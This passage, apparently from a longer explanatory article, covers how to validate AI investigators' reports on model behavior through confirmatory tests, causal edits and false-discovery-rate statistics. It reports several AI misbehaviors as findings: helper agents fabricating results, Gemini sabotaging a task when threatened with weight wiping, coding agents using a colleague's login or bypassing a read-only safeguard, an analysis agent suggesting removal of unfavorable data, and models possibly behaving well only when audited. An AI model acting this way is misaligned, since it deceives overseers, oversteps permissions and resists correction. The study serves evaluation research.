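- Agents produce a great deal of research quickly. Reviewers have less time for each piece, and connections between pieces are harder to see.
- Research on very advanced AI may eventually rely on arguments that no human can follow.

The first four could already affect behavior reports. For example, an investigator that learned from human ratings might have learned to include a plausible control group whether or not it is the right one. The fifth doesn't seem relevant yet, since claims about flattery or French politics are easy to understand.

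This is still mostly an argument about the future, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many errors by current models are relatively easy to catch. The two rejected papers had errors of this kind. Their flaws were overgeneralization and hand-picked data, which are also found in human research, and the reviewers were confident in their verdicts. However, when a study relies on expert reviewers, its error count includes only the errors they found.

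### Ten clean reports with the same weakness

Bowkis and colleagues also describe how an assessment can be wrong even if every report behind it is correct. In their example, ten papers each give some evidence that a model isn't scheming. Together they look convincing, but if all ten rely on the same doubtful theory of how models behave, the real risk is much higher than it seems.

The effect can be large, as a made-up example shows. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a target has some hidden behavior, and each audit would miss it half the time. If ten independent audits find nothing, the chance that the behavior exists falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that the target recognizes this kind of audit and behaves well in all ten. The chance of ten clean reports despite the behavior is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.101. The chance that the behavior exists becomes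 0.101 / 1.101, or about 9%, which is roughly ninety times higher. A hundred more clean audits of the same kind would barely lower it.

In each of the ten reports, the investigator claims only that it saw nothing in its own tests. All ten could therefore be accurate, and a reviewer who checks them one at a time will approve them all. Someone has to look for what the reports have in common, such as the same investigator, style of prompt or assumption about how a model would hide. Bowkis and colleagues mention engineering methods for mapping such dependencies, but these can cover only the dependencies people have thought of. The reports are easier to combine if an agent picks out a few key ones, but the result then depends on the agent's judgment of which reports matter.

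### Smaller questions, AI assistance and the process behind a report

Experts can judge a report in parts. For claim 3, a reviewer can check the quotations and counts against the log, then judge only whether the other companies have comparable failings. That still takes judgment, but less than deciding whether the model avoids criticizing its developer. Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting up a task is useful as long as the parts are easier to judge than the whole. But they point out that some parts remain fuzzy, and that existing methods don't cover how to recombine answers that are uncertain and correlated.

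Reviewers can also use AI assistance. In the study of the two rejected papers, automated reviews of the agents' drafts raised many of the same objections as the experts, including the hand-picked traits and the leap from a few failed signals to a general conclusion. But they mixed the fatal problems with many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. The automated reviews were also more lenient than the experts, mostly returning a "weak reject", and one outside tool recommended accepting early drafts. Since both papers were bad, the study can't show whether the automated reviewers would have recognized a good one. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier work in which model-written reviews gave more weight to technical validity and less to novelty than experts did. That would matter less for a behavior report than for a conference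 paper. A sensible approach is to have a model list possible flaws and an expert decide which of them would overturn a claim.

AI assistance can improve human review only up to a point. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that a large team of untrained online workers could evaluate new work in string theory, even if they split up the task and listened to AIs debate it. He suggests testing how much assistance helps by planting subtle mistakes in research, choosing people who miss them, and checking whether they do better with AI help. The same experiment would work with false claims planted in a characterization report.

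Carlsmith also distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. A detective may believe an alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because the suspect doesn't seem able to invent such a story. The same story from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence. A manager's code review may catch honest mistakes but not bugs that a programmer hid on purpose, so the manager also needs some reason to think that the programmer isn't hiding any. Reviewers usually know less about an AI investigator's abilities and motives than about a colleague's, which makes the same report harder to evaluate when it comes from an AI.

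A reviewer can get some of that knowledge from the investigator's record on planted behaviors and from its logs. One agent in the study planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. The logs also showed five cases in which helper agents invented or misrepresented results. The main agent caught all five, so the finished papers showed no sign of them. Before trusting the investigator's next report, a reviewer would want to know how often helper agents do this and how reliably the main agent catches it.

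Carlsmith describes another way to evaluate the process, by testing an AI on problems that people can grade and using the results to predict its performance on slightly harder ones. If an AI investigator is usually right about a model's answer length and formatting, people have some reason to trust its findings about flattery, but rather less reason to trust its findings about deception. He warns that this method fails if the AI deliberately behaves well whenever people can check its work.

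### Claims that the target model can settle

How much these replies help depends on the kind of claim. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about experiments on language models, which researchers can run quickly and vary in almost any way. He is more worried about what he calls conceptual research, where people can't check an answer against data or a proof and have to rely on thinking and arguing. A commenter on the LessWrong version of his essay objected that developers can ultimately measure AI capabilities by things like revenue, while alignment "can only be evaluated via potentially faulty human judgement".

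That objection is too strong for most of the five-claim report. Anyone can test whether beginners get shorter answers by asking the target model enough questions, so the expert doesn't have to rely on judgment. The test is easy to repeat and harmless, so it provides the feedback that Bowkis and colleagues worry is missing. Claims 2 to 4 take more judgment, but the expert can break them into comparisons, have a model draft the prompts and check those prompts by hand.

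Their argument is much stronger for a claim that a model wouldn't sabotage its developer if it had a real opportunity, which nobody can safely test. It is also strong for any overall verdict that combines many findings, including a more careful version of claim 5. A team with only 20 hours of an expert's time could therefore leave the word counts in claim 1 to a script. The expert could work on the company comparisons in claim 3 and on what the investigator would have had to test before it could call the model well aligned.

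## Testing a report's claims on new data

A confirmatory test checks a claim on data that played no part in producing it. A simple example is using a script to count words in new responses. The data has to be new because an investigator that compares many features of the same few hundred responses will find some differences that are due only to chance. Rereading those responses won't expose them, but most will disappear in a fresh set. Confirmatory tests also work for praise, tone or harmful advice, as long as a judge can recognize the behavior in a response.

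### From a claim to a prediction

Claim 2 of the five-claim report is that the target overpraises users' own writing. The grader first has to turn this into a prediction that could fail, such as "When users ask for feedback on their own essays, the target praises the essays more than its previous version does." Like the earlier test with a stranger's essay, this prediction can fail even if claim 2 is true. It can also succeed when the target's praise is fair, if the previous version was unusually harsh. The test with a stranger's essay avoids that second problem, so a careful grader might run both.

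Next, the grader fixes everything that someone could later adjust to help or hurt the claim. This includes the comparison model, the wording of the request, the number of responses, and the essays, which the investigator must not have seen. A grader who chooses the essays after reading the responses can get almost any result.

The grader then collects one response to each essay from each model and gives each pair to a judge, which picks the response with more praise or answers that neither stands out. The grader shows the responses in random order, without the models' names, and doesn't tell the judge which model the claim is about, because the judge's expectations could otherwise bias its choice.

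### Frequency and accuracy

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, use two numbers to summarize such a test. For each pair of responses, the verdict J is 1 if the judge sees the behavior and attributes it to the model that the claim names, −1 if it picks the other model, and 0 if it picks neither. For n pairs:

frequency = (number of pairs where J is 1 or −1) / n

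accuracy = (number of pairs where J is 1) / (number of pairs where J is 1 or −1)

Suppose the grader tests claim 2 on 200 held-out pairs. The judge sees a difference in praise in 60 of them and picks the target in 48 of those 60. Frequency is 60 / 200 = 0.30, and accuracy is 48 / 60 = 0.80. A judge picking at random would have less than a two-in-a-million chance of choosing the target at least 48 times out of 60, so luck is an implausible explanation. The exact accuracy is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 68% to 89%. Neither number measures how much more the target praises, because a slightly warmer reply counts the same as a gushing one.

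It's tempting to combine the two numbers, and earlier work did something similar by subtracting the wrong verdicts from the right ones and dividing by n. For claim 2 that gives (48 − 12) / 200 = 0.18. In general:

combined score = frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

Kempf and colleagues object that very different claims can get the same combined score. A behavior that appears in 10% of pairs and always points to the right model scores 0.1, and so does one that appears in every pair but points to the right model only 55% of the time. The first would be much more useful for predicting what a model will do.

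### Claims about three pairs of models

Kempf and colleagues applied these measures to claims from two automatic methods. In one, a language model lists differences between two models' responses, and another step groups those differences into claims. The other uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, to find features more common in one model's responses. Both methods formed their claims on 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and the judge tested the claims on 500 others.

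The first pair was a small Qwen model and a copy that researchers had trained on risky financial advice. The claim that the copy gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice applied to only 17 of the 500 prompts (a frequency of 3.4%), but the judge picked the copy all 17 times (an accuracy of 100%). With so few cases, the true accuracy could be as low as about 80%. The claim that the copy gives much shorter replies had a frequency of 82.6% and an accuracy of 94.2%. The combined score would be 0.03 for harmful advice and 0.73 for short replies, so a team that sorted its findings by that score might never reach the harmful advice.

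For the second pair, two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one claim was that the preview version uses more tables. Its frequency was 11.4% and its accuracy 96.5%. A text search can find tables without a judge. Kempf and colleagues counted them and found that the share of responses with a table rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. The judge's figure is reasonably close to that increase, which is some evidence that its frequencies reflect real rates, at least for behavior this easy to see. Other claims about Gemini were less accurate. Average accuracy was 63% for one method and 72% for the other, where guessing would give 50%.

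The third pair was a Gemma model and a copy trained to assume that the user is a woman. Neither method found this behavior. Their reports described the copy's answers as shorter, less detailed and sometimes repetitive, which was true but only a side effect of the training. The copy did assume a female user when the researchers asked questions such as "What should I wear to a wedding?" But only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts seemed likely to bring out the behavior. The team sampled 200 responses to each of those prompts from both models, and fewer than 7% of either model's responses assumed a female user.

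This failure affects the grading as well as the search. If an investigator had reported that the copy assumes its users are women, a grader who tested the claim on these prompts would have found no clear difference and rejected a correct answer.

### Ratings for interest and abstraction

A claim can pass a confirmatory test and still be trivial, and an investigator that expects such tests has a reason to choose easy claims. Kempf and colleagues therefore had three language models rate each claim from 1 to 5 for interestingness and for level of abstraction, and averaged the ratings. The raters had to assume that the claim was true, so that the ratings measured something separate from accuracy. An abstraction score of 1 means that the claim is about particular words or punctuation marks, and 5 means that it describes a broad pattern of behavior. Here are some of the results:

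| Claim | Accuracy | Frequency | Interest | Abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen copy gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% | 2.67 | 5.0 |
| Qwen copy gives possibly harmful advice and presents it as simple or certain | 96.5% | 17.2% | 4.33 | 5.0 |
| Qwen copy uses more connecting words where it encourages harm | 91.1% | 9.0% | 4.33 | 3.33 |
| Qwen copy gives much shorter replies | 94.2% | 82.6% | 1.67 | 4.0 |
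| Gemini preview uses more tables | 96.5% | 11.4% | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Gemini preview uses more of the characters that draw tables | 95.7% | 9.2% | 1.0 | 1.33 |

The abstraction scores look sensible. The last two claims describe the same change, but most readers would find "more tables" easier to use than a remark about pipes and hyphens. A higher score isn't always better, though, because a very abstract claim like "Model A produces better responses" gives a developer nothing to act on.

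The interest scores are harder to trust. The raters gave both claims about tables the minimum, which seems right, but they gave the plain statement about harmful advice only 2.67 and the odd claim about connecting words 4.33. A safety team would surely rather receive the plain statement. Kempf and colleagues acknowledge that both properties are subjective and put more weight on the rankings than on the scores. But even the ranking seems to depend on the wording here, so these ratings could help a grader discard remarks about formatting but shouldn't decide which safety finding comes first.

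### Confirmed claims that miss the main fact

In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) developed a similar test that shows the judge one response at a time. They sort prompts into groups by topic and split each group in two. A language model reads 20 pairs of responses from the first half and writes a claim about how the two models differ. The second half is for testing. All responses to a prompt stay in the same half, because otherwise the test set could contain near copies of the responses used to write the claim.

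A second model then acts as the blinded judge. It reads the claim and a held-out response from one of the two models, and gives a score from 0 to 100 for how well the response fits the description of model 1. The result of the whole test is an AUC (area under the curve), which has a simple meaning here:

AUC = P(a random model 1 response scores higher than a random model 2 response) + ½ × P(they tie)

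If the judge scores three responses from model 1 at 90, 70 and 40, and three from model 2 at 60, 30 and 20, there are nine ways to pair a model 1 response with a model 2 response. The model 1 response has the higher score in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. A useless claim has an AUC of about 0.5, and one that separates the models perfectly has an AUC of 1.

With N responses, half from each model, luck alone makes the AUC of a useless claim vary by about 1/√(3N), or 0.04 for 200 responses. By a standard calculation in the study, a grader who tests a single claim at the usual 5% level needs about 92 responses for an 80% chance of confirming a true AUC of 0.65. A grader who tests many claims has to set a stricter threshold and so needs more responses. Even so, forming and testing a claim cost Pope and colleagues about nine cents on average, while the 20-hour expert review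 described earlier would cost $400 per claim.

To check that the method finds real differences, the team told a copy of a Gemini model to answer like a certain kind of person, such as someone politically conservative, narcissistic or interested in music. They did this for 36 personas, with four runs each, and tested prompts on 35 topics other than the persona. In every run, at least one of the 35 resulting claims identified the persona.

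Requiring only one match out of 35 is a weak test, especially since another language model decided what counted as a match. In a check of 60 claims, that model agreed with two human raters 83% and 77% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other (77%). If it wrongly labeled 5% of claims as matches, 83% of runs would contain at least one false match. The average match rate is better evidence, because on average 65% of topics led to a claim that matched the persona.

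The other 35% matter more for grading. On average, 34.6 of the 35 claims in each run passed the test, so about 12 passed without identifying the persona. Their average AUC was 0.90, compared with 0.96 for the claims that did identify it. Both are far above chance, and the two groups overlap enough that a grader can't tell from an AUC of 0.93 whether a claim identified the persona.

These 12 or so claims may have been true, but most described a related, less specific trait. For example, if the copy has to answer as a Hindu, a report could claim that it speaks as a person with beliefs while the original speaks as a neutral AI. That claim would be true and easy to confirm, but it would fit a Buddhist or utilitarian persona equally well. A grader who only counts confirmed claims won't notice when they miss the main fact about a model.

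A claim can also pass when only one part of it is true. Pope and colleagues point out that their claims often combine several differences in tone, content and style, because any of them can help the judge tell the models apart. The claim about connecting words and harm may have passed only because the judge recognized the harm. A grader should split such a claim and test the parts separately, even though each part will probably get a lower score than the whole.

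### Behaviors too rare to show up

Suppose a target insults its user on one prompt in 1,000. A grader who sends 300 prompts has a 74% chance (0.999³⁰⁰) of seeing no insults, and would need to send about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. As a rule of thumb, if a behavior doesn't appear in the responses to n prompts, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence). Three hundred clean responses therefore rule out only rates above roughly 1%, and a 1% rate of insults would be alarming in a product with millions of users.

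Comparing two models takes many more prompts. If the target insults users on one prompt in 1,000 and its previous version does so on one in 2,000, the grader needs to run about 47,000 prompts on each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Choosing prompts that are more likely to trigger the behavior helps more than adding prompts. If the insults come mostly in arguments about football, and the target insults the user in a tenth of those, 30 football arguments have a 96% chance of producing at least one insult. The report then has to state that the 10% rate applies to football arguments. If football arguments make up 1% of ordinary conversations, they account for one insult per 1,000 conversations. Choosing prompts this way only works if someone has already guessed that football matters. Pope and colleagues warn that their method tests typical responses and may miss rare failures.

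When a test finds nothing, the grader also needs to know whether the test could have detected the behavior. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a post by Google DeepMind researchers, describes a good way to check. The team gave Gemini models coding tasks in the company's real safety research code, where a misaligned model would have had a reason to sabotage the work. They saw no scheming without extra prompting. They then reran the tests with prompts that gave the model a hidden goal or pushed it to act on its own initiative, and scheming and sabotage became more frequent in every test. The tests can therefore detect sabotage, at least when a model has been prompted in these ways.

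Some tests never give the target an opportunity to show the behavior being tested. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, an AI auditor continued real coding sessions and set up situations in which a coding agent might overstep its instructions. In one, the agent's login failed while a colleague's login details were in a nearby file. The narrow judge found that the agents used the colleague's login in only 1–6% of sessions, depending on the model. But in some sessions, the agent never ran a command that would have revealed the file, and those sessions still counted as good behavior.

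### The choice of prompts and the judge

The result of a confirmatory test applies only to the prompts the grader used. Pope and colleagues compared a Llama model with a version that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. On prompts about personality and values, none of the 135 claims passed. On prompts that asked for the rest of a Wikipedia sentence about a person or group, an average of 10 out of 50 passed, because the altered model more often left blanks or got facts wrong. A grader who used only the first set would have concluded that the training had no side effects. If the report is for a particular company, the best prompts are probably a sample of what its users send.

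Replacing the judge can also change how many claims pass. Pope and colleagues reran their tests with three different judges. For a model in which they had edited ten facts, an average of 29 claims passed with a Qwen judge, 17 with GPT-5-nano and 14 with a Gemini judge. They reran the whole procedure each time, so the judge may not explain the entire gap. The ranking of models was steadier than the counts, since all three judges agreed on which of three altered models had changed the most and which the least.

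New data doesn't correct a judge's mistakes. Random mistakes make true claims look weaker. Suppose the target really gives more praise in 90% of the relevant pairs, but the judge gets 10% of pairs wrong. The measured accuracy will be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Systematic mistakes are worse, because they can confirm a false claim. If the target writes longer replies and the judge mistakes length for praise, claim 2 will pass even if it is false, no matter how many new essays are tested.

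Some behavior is hard for any judge to label consistently. In the study of the model that assumes a female user, Kempf and colleagues found two travel articles with almost the same advice about modest dress, "especially for women". The judge classified one as assuming a female reader and the other as neutral.

People can check the judge by labeling a sample themselves, without seeing its verdicts. For the continuation audits, a person did this with ten sessions for each of three judges. Two judges agreed with the person on every session that the person could decide. The third checked whether an agent changed files when the user had only asked a question, and it agreed with the person on 7 of 10 sessions. In the other three, the agent had edited only comments or documents, which the person didn't count as a change. The researchers sided with the judge because their written definition covered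 any file. That is fair, but a reader who cares only about changes to working code should expect a lower rate than the reported one.

### Testing a cause by changing one thing

Comparing two models can show that they behave differently, but not why. To test a suspected cause, researchers change it, leave everything else alone and sample the same model again. A grader can already test Claim 1 this way, by adding or removing the sentence in which users call themselves beginners.

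Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated this kind of test for surprising behavior in ordinary conversations. In one conversation, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script, and it got the range of the script's random number function wrong in 26 of 30 responses. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min". After the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses. Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also caused the mistake, while neutral names such as "multiplier" and "offset" didn't. An investigation like this includes 5 to 15 experiments and costs about $1–2.

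Karvonen and colleagues base the correct answers only on measured results, not on the investigators' written explanations, because many of those explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. The claim that an edit matters counts as true if the edit changes the behavior's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changes the rate by 15 points or less. They also filter out edits that alter several things at once, since nobody could tell which alteration caused the change.

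A repeated run can also turn out differently by luck. *ReplayRCA* (2026), which looks for the step that made an AI agent fail at a task, handles this with a placebo. The procedure restores the situation just before the suspected step, replaces the agent's action with another, and lets the agent continue five times. It then does the same with the original action:

causal repair = success rate after the new action − success rate after the original action

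If the agent succeeds in three of five runs after the new action and two of five after the original one, the repair's estimated effect is 20 percentage points. Without the placebo runs, which repeat the original action, the estimate would be 60 points.

An explanation may also fit only the case that suggested it. *ProbeAgent* (2026) tests explanations of an agent's failures by building a new, related task and checking whether the same error recurs. For example, if an agent adds up sales figures but fails to save the required report, a grader could check whether it also fails to save the report in an inventory task.

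The best experiments separate two explanations that both fit the original result. In another of the continuation audits, an agent had to edit a file that was set to read-only. Three models each got around the restriction in 87–94 of 100 sessions. The agents may have been disregarding a safeguard, or they may have thought the file's permissions were broken. The researchers repeated the same 100 sessions with an added project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped completely, which supports the second explanation for those two. Kimi K3 still got around the restriction in 13 sessions, and in one it acknowledged the rule and then reasoned that it needed to work around it.

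### What Gram's investigator can show about motives

The investigator that Lindner and colleagues added to their Gram audits tests causes in this way. It starts from a conversation in which Gemini misbehaved and rebuilds the scenario as a fixed environment with the same instructions and tools, adjusting it until the misbehavior recurs reliably. This step is necessary because the original auditor improvises its side of the conversation, so two runs of the same audit can differ in many ways at once. The investigator then forms hypotheses about the cause, removes or changes parts of the scenario, and measures how the rate of misbehavior changes.

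In the post on Gemini, the model had to summarize a budget spreadsheet that recommended replacing it, and it sometimes sabotaged the work. The investigator found that removing a sentence about wiping the model's weights cut the sabotage rate from 6.2% to 0.2%. About 130 runs of each version would usually be enough to confirm a difference that large. Removing descriptions of the model as "a powerful agentic AI" in a "sandboxed environment" lowered the rate further. If that means below 0.2%, confirming it would take about 4,000 runs of each version.

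Gram's investigator tests causes, and the threat clearly matters in this scenario. But the researchers call the pipeline experimental, and they already knew about this misbehavior. The investigator also tested the cause in the same scenario where it had found it. A confirmatory test would put a similar threat into scenarios the investigator hadn't seen and check whether sabotage increases.

Even that wouldn't establish the motive. Gemini may sabotage the work to avoid being replaced. But the researchers also found that when Gemini recognizes a scenario as fictional, it tends to play the part of a misaligned AI. A sentence about wiping weights makes the scenario both more threatening and more like science fiction, so both explanations predict less sabotage without it. A grader could replace that sentence with an equally dramatic one about wiping another model's weights. If the sabotage stayed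 near 6%, the drama would be the more likely cause. If it disappeared, self-preservation would become more plausible, though Gemini might still be playing a character who wants to survive.

A commenter on the post asked how much of the sabotage came from particular phrases and how much from misalignment. One of the researchers replied that being too sensitive to such phrases is effectively a misalignment problem, because people won't avoid them all. This seems right for deciding whether to deploy the model. A company needs to know how often the sabotage happens and what triggers it, and tests can measure both without determining the model's motive.

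Tools that read a model's internal activity have so far had discouraging results in finding motives. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent three such tools and asked it to predict which edits to a prompt would change a model's behavior. The agent did no better with the tools than with the conversation alone. The tools often picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but almost never the connection between them. They deserve even less trust when nobody can check the answer, as the researchers could here.

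A grader can still confirm part of a claim about motives. For claim 3, the grader can use the matched questions about other companies to check whether the target reliably criticizes its developer more gently. If it does, the target may be protecting its developer, or it may have read more favorable articles about its developer in training. This test would give the same result in both cases.

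## Measuring and limiting the share of false claims in a report

A confirmatory test on new data removes most false claims, but at the usual 5% significance level, about one in twenty passes by luck. An investigator that tests hundreds of ideas will therefore report several false ones. Statistical methods for limiting the share of false claims work fairly well on behavior reports, though they also throw out some true claims.

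### How false claims accumulate

Suppose an investigator tests 200 hypotheses about a target, and 10 of them are true. If its tests detect 80% of the true hypotheses and wrongly accept about 5% of the false ones, it will report 8 true claims and about 9.5 false ones. More than half of the claims in its report are then false, even though it ran every test correctly.

The standard measure of this problem starts from a single report:

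false discovery proportion = false claims in the report / all claims in the report

The false discovery rate is the expected value of the share of false claims in a report, or roughly the average share over many reports produced the same way. An empty report counts as 0. A rate of 10% could mean that about 10% of the claims in every report are false, or that one report in ten is entirely false and the rest contain no false claims.

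The share of false claims in a report depends on how many real faults there are to find. *AuditBench* reports that after the team fixed a training bug that made some models write the user's next message, its scanner still flagged a few transcripts for that fault, and all of those flags were false positives.

Choosing the most striking results also exaggerates them. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) looked for patterns in the mistakes Claude Haiku 4.5 made when it had to find codes in a set of linked tables. The model's error rate was higher on questions that needed three lookups than on those that needed one, by 67 percentage points in the first half of the data and 48 in the second. A drop like this is typical when researchers use the same data to select a pattern and measure it, although three of the smaller gaps grew in the second half.

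An analyst's working hours used to limit how long they could search data for a positive result, but AI agents make it easy to keep searching. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff analyze product experiments. In some sessions, it recommended ways to get a positive result, such as removing readings from unfavorable days. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) warns that agents also make selective analysis much harder to detect. An investigator can search in a similar way, by rewording its prompts or dropping topics until a difference appears. A grader therefore needs a record of every hypothesis the investigator tried, including the ones it left out of the report.

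### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

The most common way to control the false discovery rate uses p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if the claim is false. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own limit:

limit for rank k = k × (target rate) / (number of hypotheses tested)

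It then finds the last p-value in the ranking that is within its limit, and accepts that claim and all those ranked above it. Suppose an investigator tests five claims and the target rate is 0.05:

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.04 | No |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.05 | No |

Three claims pass. The older Bonferroni correction would apply the first limit, 0.01, to every claim and accept only two. It limits the chance of even one false claim, which is a stricter standard than most reports need.

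The same three claims would also pass an ordinary test at the 5% level. The procedure gives a different result if the investigator tested 20 hypotheses and reported only these five, and the other 15 had p-values above 0.05. The first three limits are then 0.0025, 0.005 and 0.0075, and only the claim with a p-value of 0.001 passes. A grader who doesn't know about the other 15 hypotheses would accept two claims too many.

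The procedure also requires valid p-values. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents frequently make subtle statistical errors that lead to wrong conclusions, even when they execute the analysis correctly. For example, an investigator might treat 50 responses to one prompt as if they came from 50 different prompts, and the procedure can't correct the resulting p-value.

Repantis and colleagues tested the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure when there were no patterns to find. They randomly shuffled the model's errors 50,000 times for each of three datasets, so that any pattern in them was false. With a target false discovery rate of 10%, Benjamini-Hochberg selected at least one pattern in 5–7% of the repetitions, and in about 1.5% after a second check on held-out data. Their own method, JANUS, compares real patterns with randomly shuffled ones and doesn't guarantee a false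 discovery rate. It selected at least one pattern in 10–23% of the repetitions, and in 3–9% after the second check.

Small samples limit what such careful methods can find. With 115 to 160 questions per dataset, JANUS confirmed a true 15-point difference in error rates less than 10% of the time. A difference had to be at least 36 points to be confirmed about 80% of the time. JANUS found no patterns on two public benchmarks, but that is weak evidence that there are none.

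### Choosing among the accepted claims

If a report's author shortens the list after the test, for example by merging overlapping claims, the guarantee may no longer hold. Specific findings are more useful but also more often false. *Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control* (Katsevich, Sabatti and Bogomolov, 2018) gives an example in which keeping only the most specific findings raises the share of false ones from one in six to one in three.

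Their solution, Focused BH, requires the author to fix the rule for dropping claims in advance. It estimates the false share for each possible p-value cutoff:

estimated false share = (hypotheses tested × cutoff) / (claims left after dropping some)

It then uses the loosest cutoff that keeps this estimate within the target. In the five-claim example, suppose the claim with a p-value of 0.001 is "the model flatters users" and the one with 0.028 is "the model flatters users about their poems". When both pass the cutoff, the author's rule is to keep the more specific one. With a cutoff of 0.028, two claims therefore remain and the estimate is 5 × 0.028 / 2 = 0.07, which is too high. A cutoff of 0.008 excludes the claim about poems, so the report keeps the general claim and the unrelated claim with a p-value of 0.008, and the estimate is 5 × 0.008 / 2 = 0.02.

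*Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (2016) shows that the guarantee still holds when people keep only the important discoveries, as long as their choice is independent of the p-values. Choosing by subject can break this condition. If an investigator's formatting claims are nearly all true and its safety claims are mostly false, p-values differ by subject, and a reader who keeps only the safety claims will keep mostly false ones, even without looking at the p-values. A team that cares mainly about safety claims should run the procedure on those claims separately.

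### False discovery rates of five investigators

The most direct measurements of AI investigators come from Google DeepMind. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, gave investigators five tasks:

- **Word count:** For which dishes does Gemini 3.5 Flash write a longer recipe in French than in English?
- **Hedging:** On which disputed topics does GPT-4o mini answer without hedging words?
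- **Cats:** When does an image model draw orange cats if the prompt doesn't specify a color?
- **Handedness:** When does it draw right-handed people?
- **Symmetry:** Which half-drawn patterns can it complete with an accurate mirror image?

They compared five kinds of investigator, none of which ran statistical tests. Self-report asks the target to describe its own behavior. Uniform probing spreads its queries evenly over a fixed list of categories, and repeated-sample probing covers fewer categories but asks each question several times. Adaptive red teaming writes each batch of difficult queries after reading the replies to the last one. The investigator agent, modeled on the one in *AuditBench*, also keeps a running log of all its queries and replies. The average false discovery rates were:

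| Investigator | Text tasks | Image tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 93% | 67% |
| Uniform probing | 70% | 67% |
| Repeated-sample probing | 63% | 59% |
| Adaptive red teaming | 45% | 51% |
| Investigator agent | 27% | 53% |

Madras and colleagues give the range as 0.4 to 0.95 in one place and 0.4 to 1 in another. Rates for individual tasks vary more, from 8% to 100%.

Some of the false claims were plausible guesses. One investigator agent claimed that an image model completes half-hidden Chinese characters correctly less than 90% of the time, but in a retest the model succeeded 95 times out of 100. Self-report produced the claim that dense patterns and dark backgrounds cause failures, but the model succeeded in 99 of 100 new attempts.

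The false discovery rate depends as much on the model behind the investigator as on the method. On the recipe task, adaptive red teaming had a rate of 83% with Gemini 3.5 Flash, 75% with GPT-4o and 8% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The order changed with repeated-sample probing, which had a rate of 82% with Gemini, 52% with Claude and 20% with GPT-4o. A team that switches models can't assume the rate it measured before will still hold.

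*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) found similar problems on models with known target behaviors. With one self-report method, 59% of all responses named a distinctive but wrong behavior, and a newer method reduced this to 29%. These figures come from comparing the responses with an answer key, so some of the "wrong" behaviors may be real.

### Estimating the rate without an answer key

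Madras and colleagues had no list of the targets' real behaviors, so they retested each reported behavior. They gave a fresh copy of the agent the claim but none of the evidence for it, and told it to try to disprove the claim as well as prove it. The copy wrote 100 new queries, ran them on the target and calculated a p-value.

The simplest estimate of the false discovery rate is the share of claims with a retest p-value above 0.05. However, it counts a true claim as false if the effect is too small to show up clearly in 100 queries. The main estimate in the study, due to the statistician John Storey, relies on how p-values behave. For false claims, they should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about half of them are above 0.5. True claims rarely have p-values that high. Doubling the number above 0.5 therefore gives an estimate of how many claims are false:

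estimated false share = 2 × (claims with p above 0.5) / (all claims)

If 6 of 20 claims have p-values above 0.5, about 12 are false, so the estimate is 60%.

Storey's method can overestimate the share of false claims. If a behavior is much rarer than the investigator claimed, the claim will nearly always have a p-value close to 1, so the formula counts it twice. For self-report on the hedging task, Storey's estimate is 100% and the simple one is 81%, so the estimates of 100% don't mean that every claim was false. The two methods mostly agree on average, so the general finding doesn't depend on which one is used.

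A more serious weakness is that the retest used the same model as the investigation, so the retest could repeat that model's misreadings and confirm a false claim. This risk is lower for the text tasks, where a script counted the words or hedges, than for judging which hand a person in a picture is using.

### E-values and the eBH rule

*Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains that Benjamini-Hochberg works when the p-values of the false claims are independent of each other and of the rest, or are positively related in a particular way. A real investigation may not meet these conditions, because its claims overlap and the investigator chooses what to test next based on earlier results.

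E-values avoid this problem. An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the claim is false. You can think of it as the amount you end up with if you start with $1 and bet that the claim is true, at odds that would give you no expected profit if it were false. If you end up with $100, either the claim is true or you were very lucky.

Madras and colleagues convert p-values into e-values with the formula

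e = κ × p^(κ − 1)

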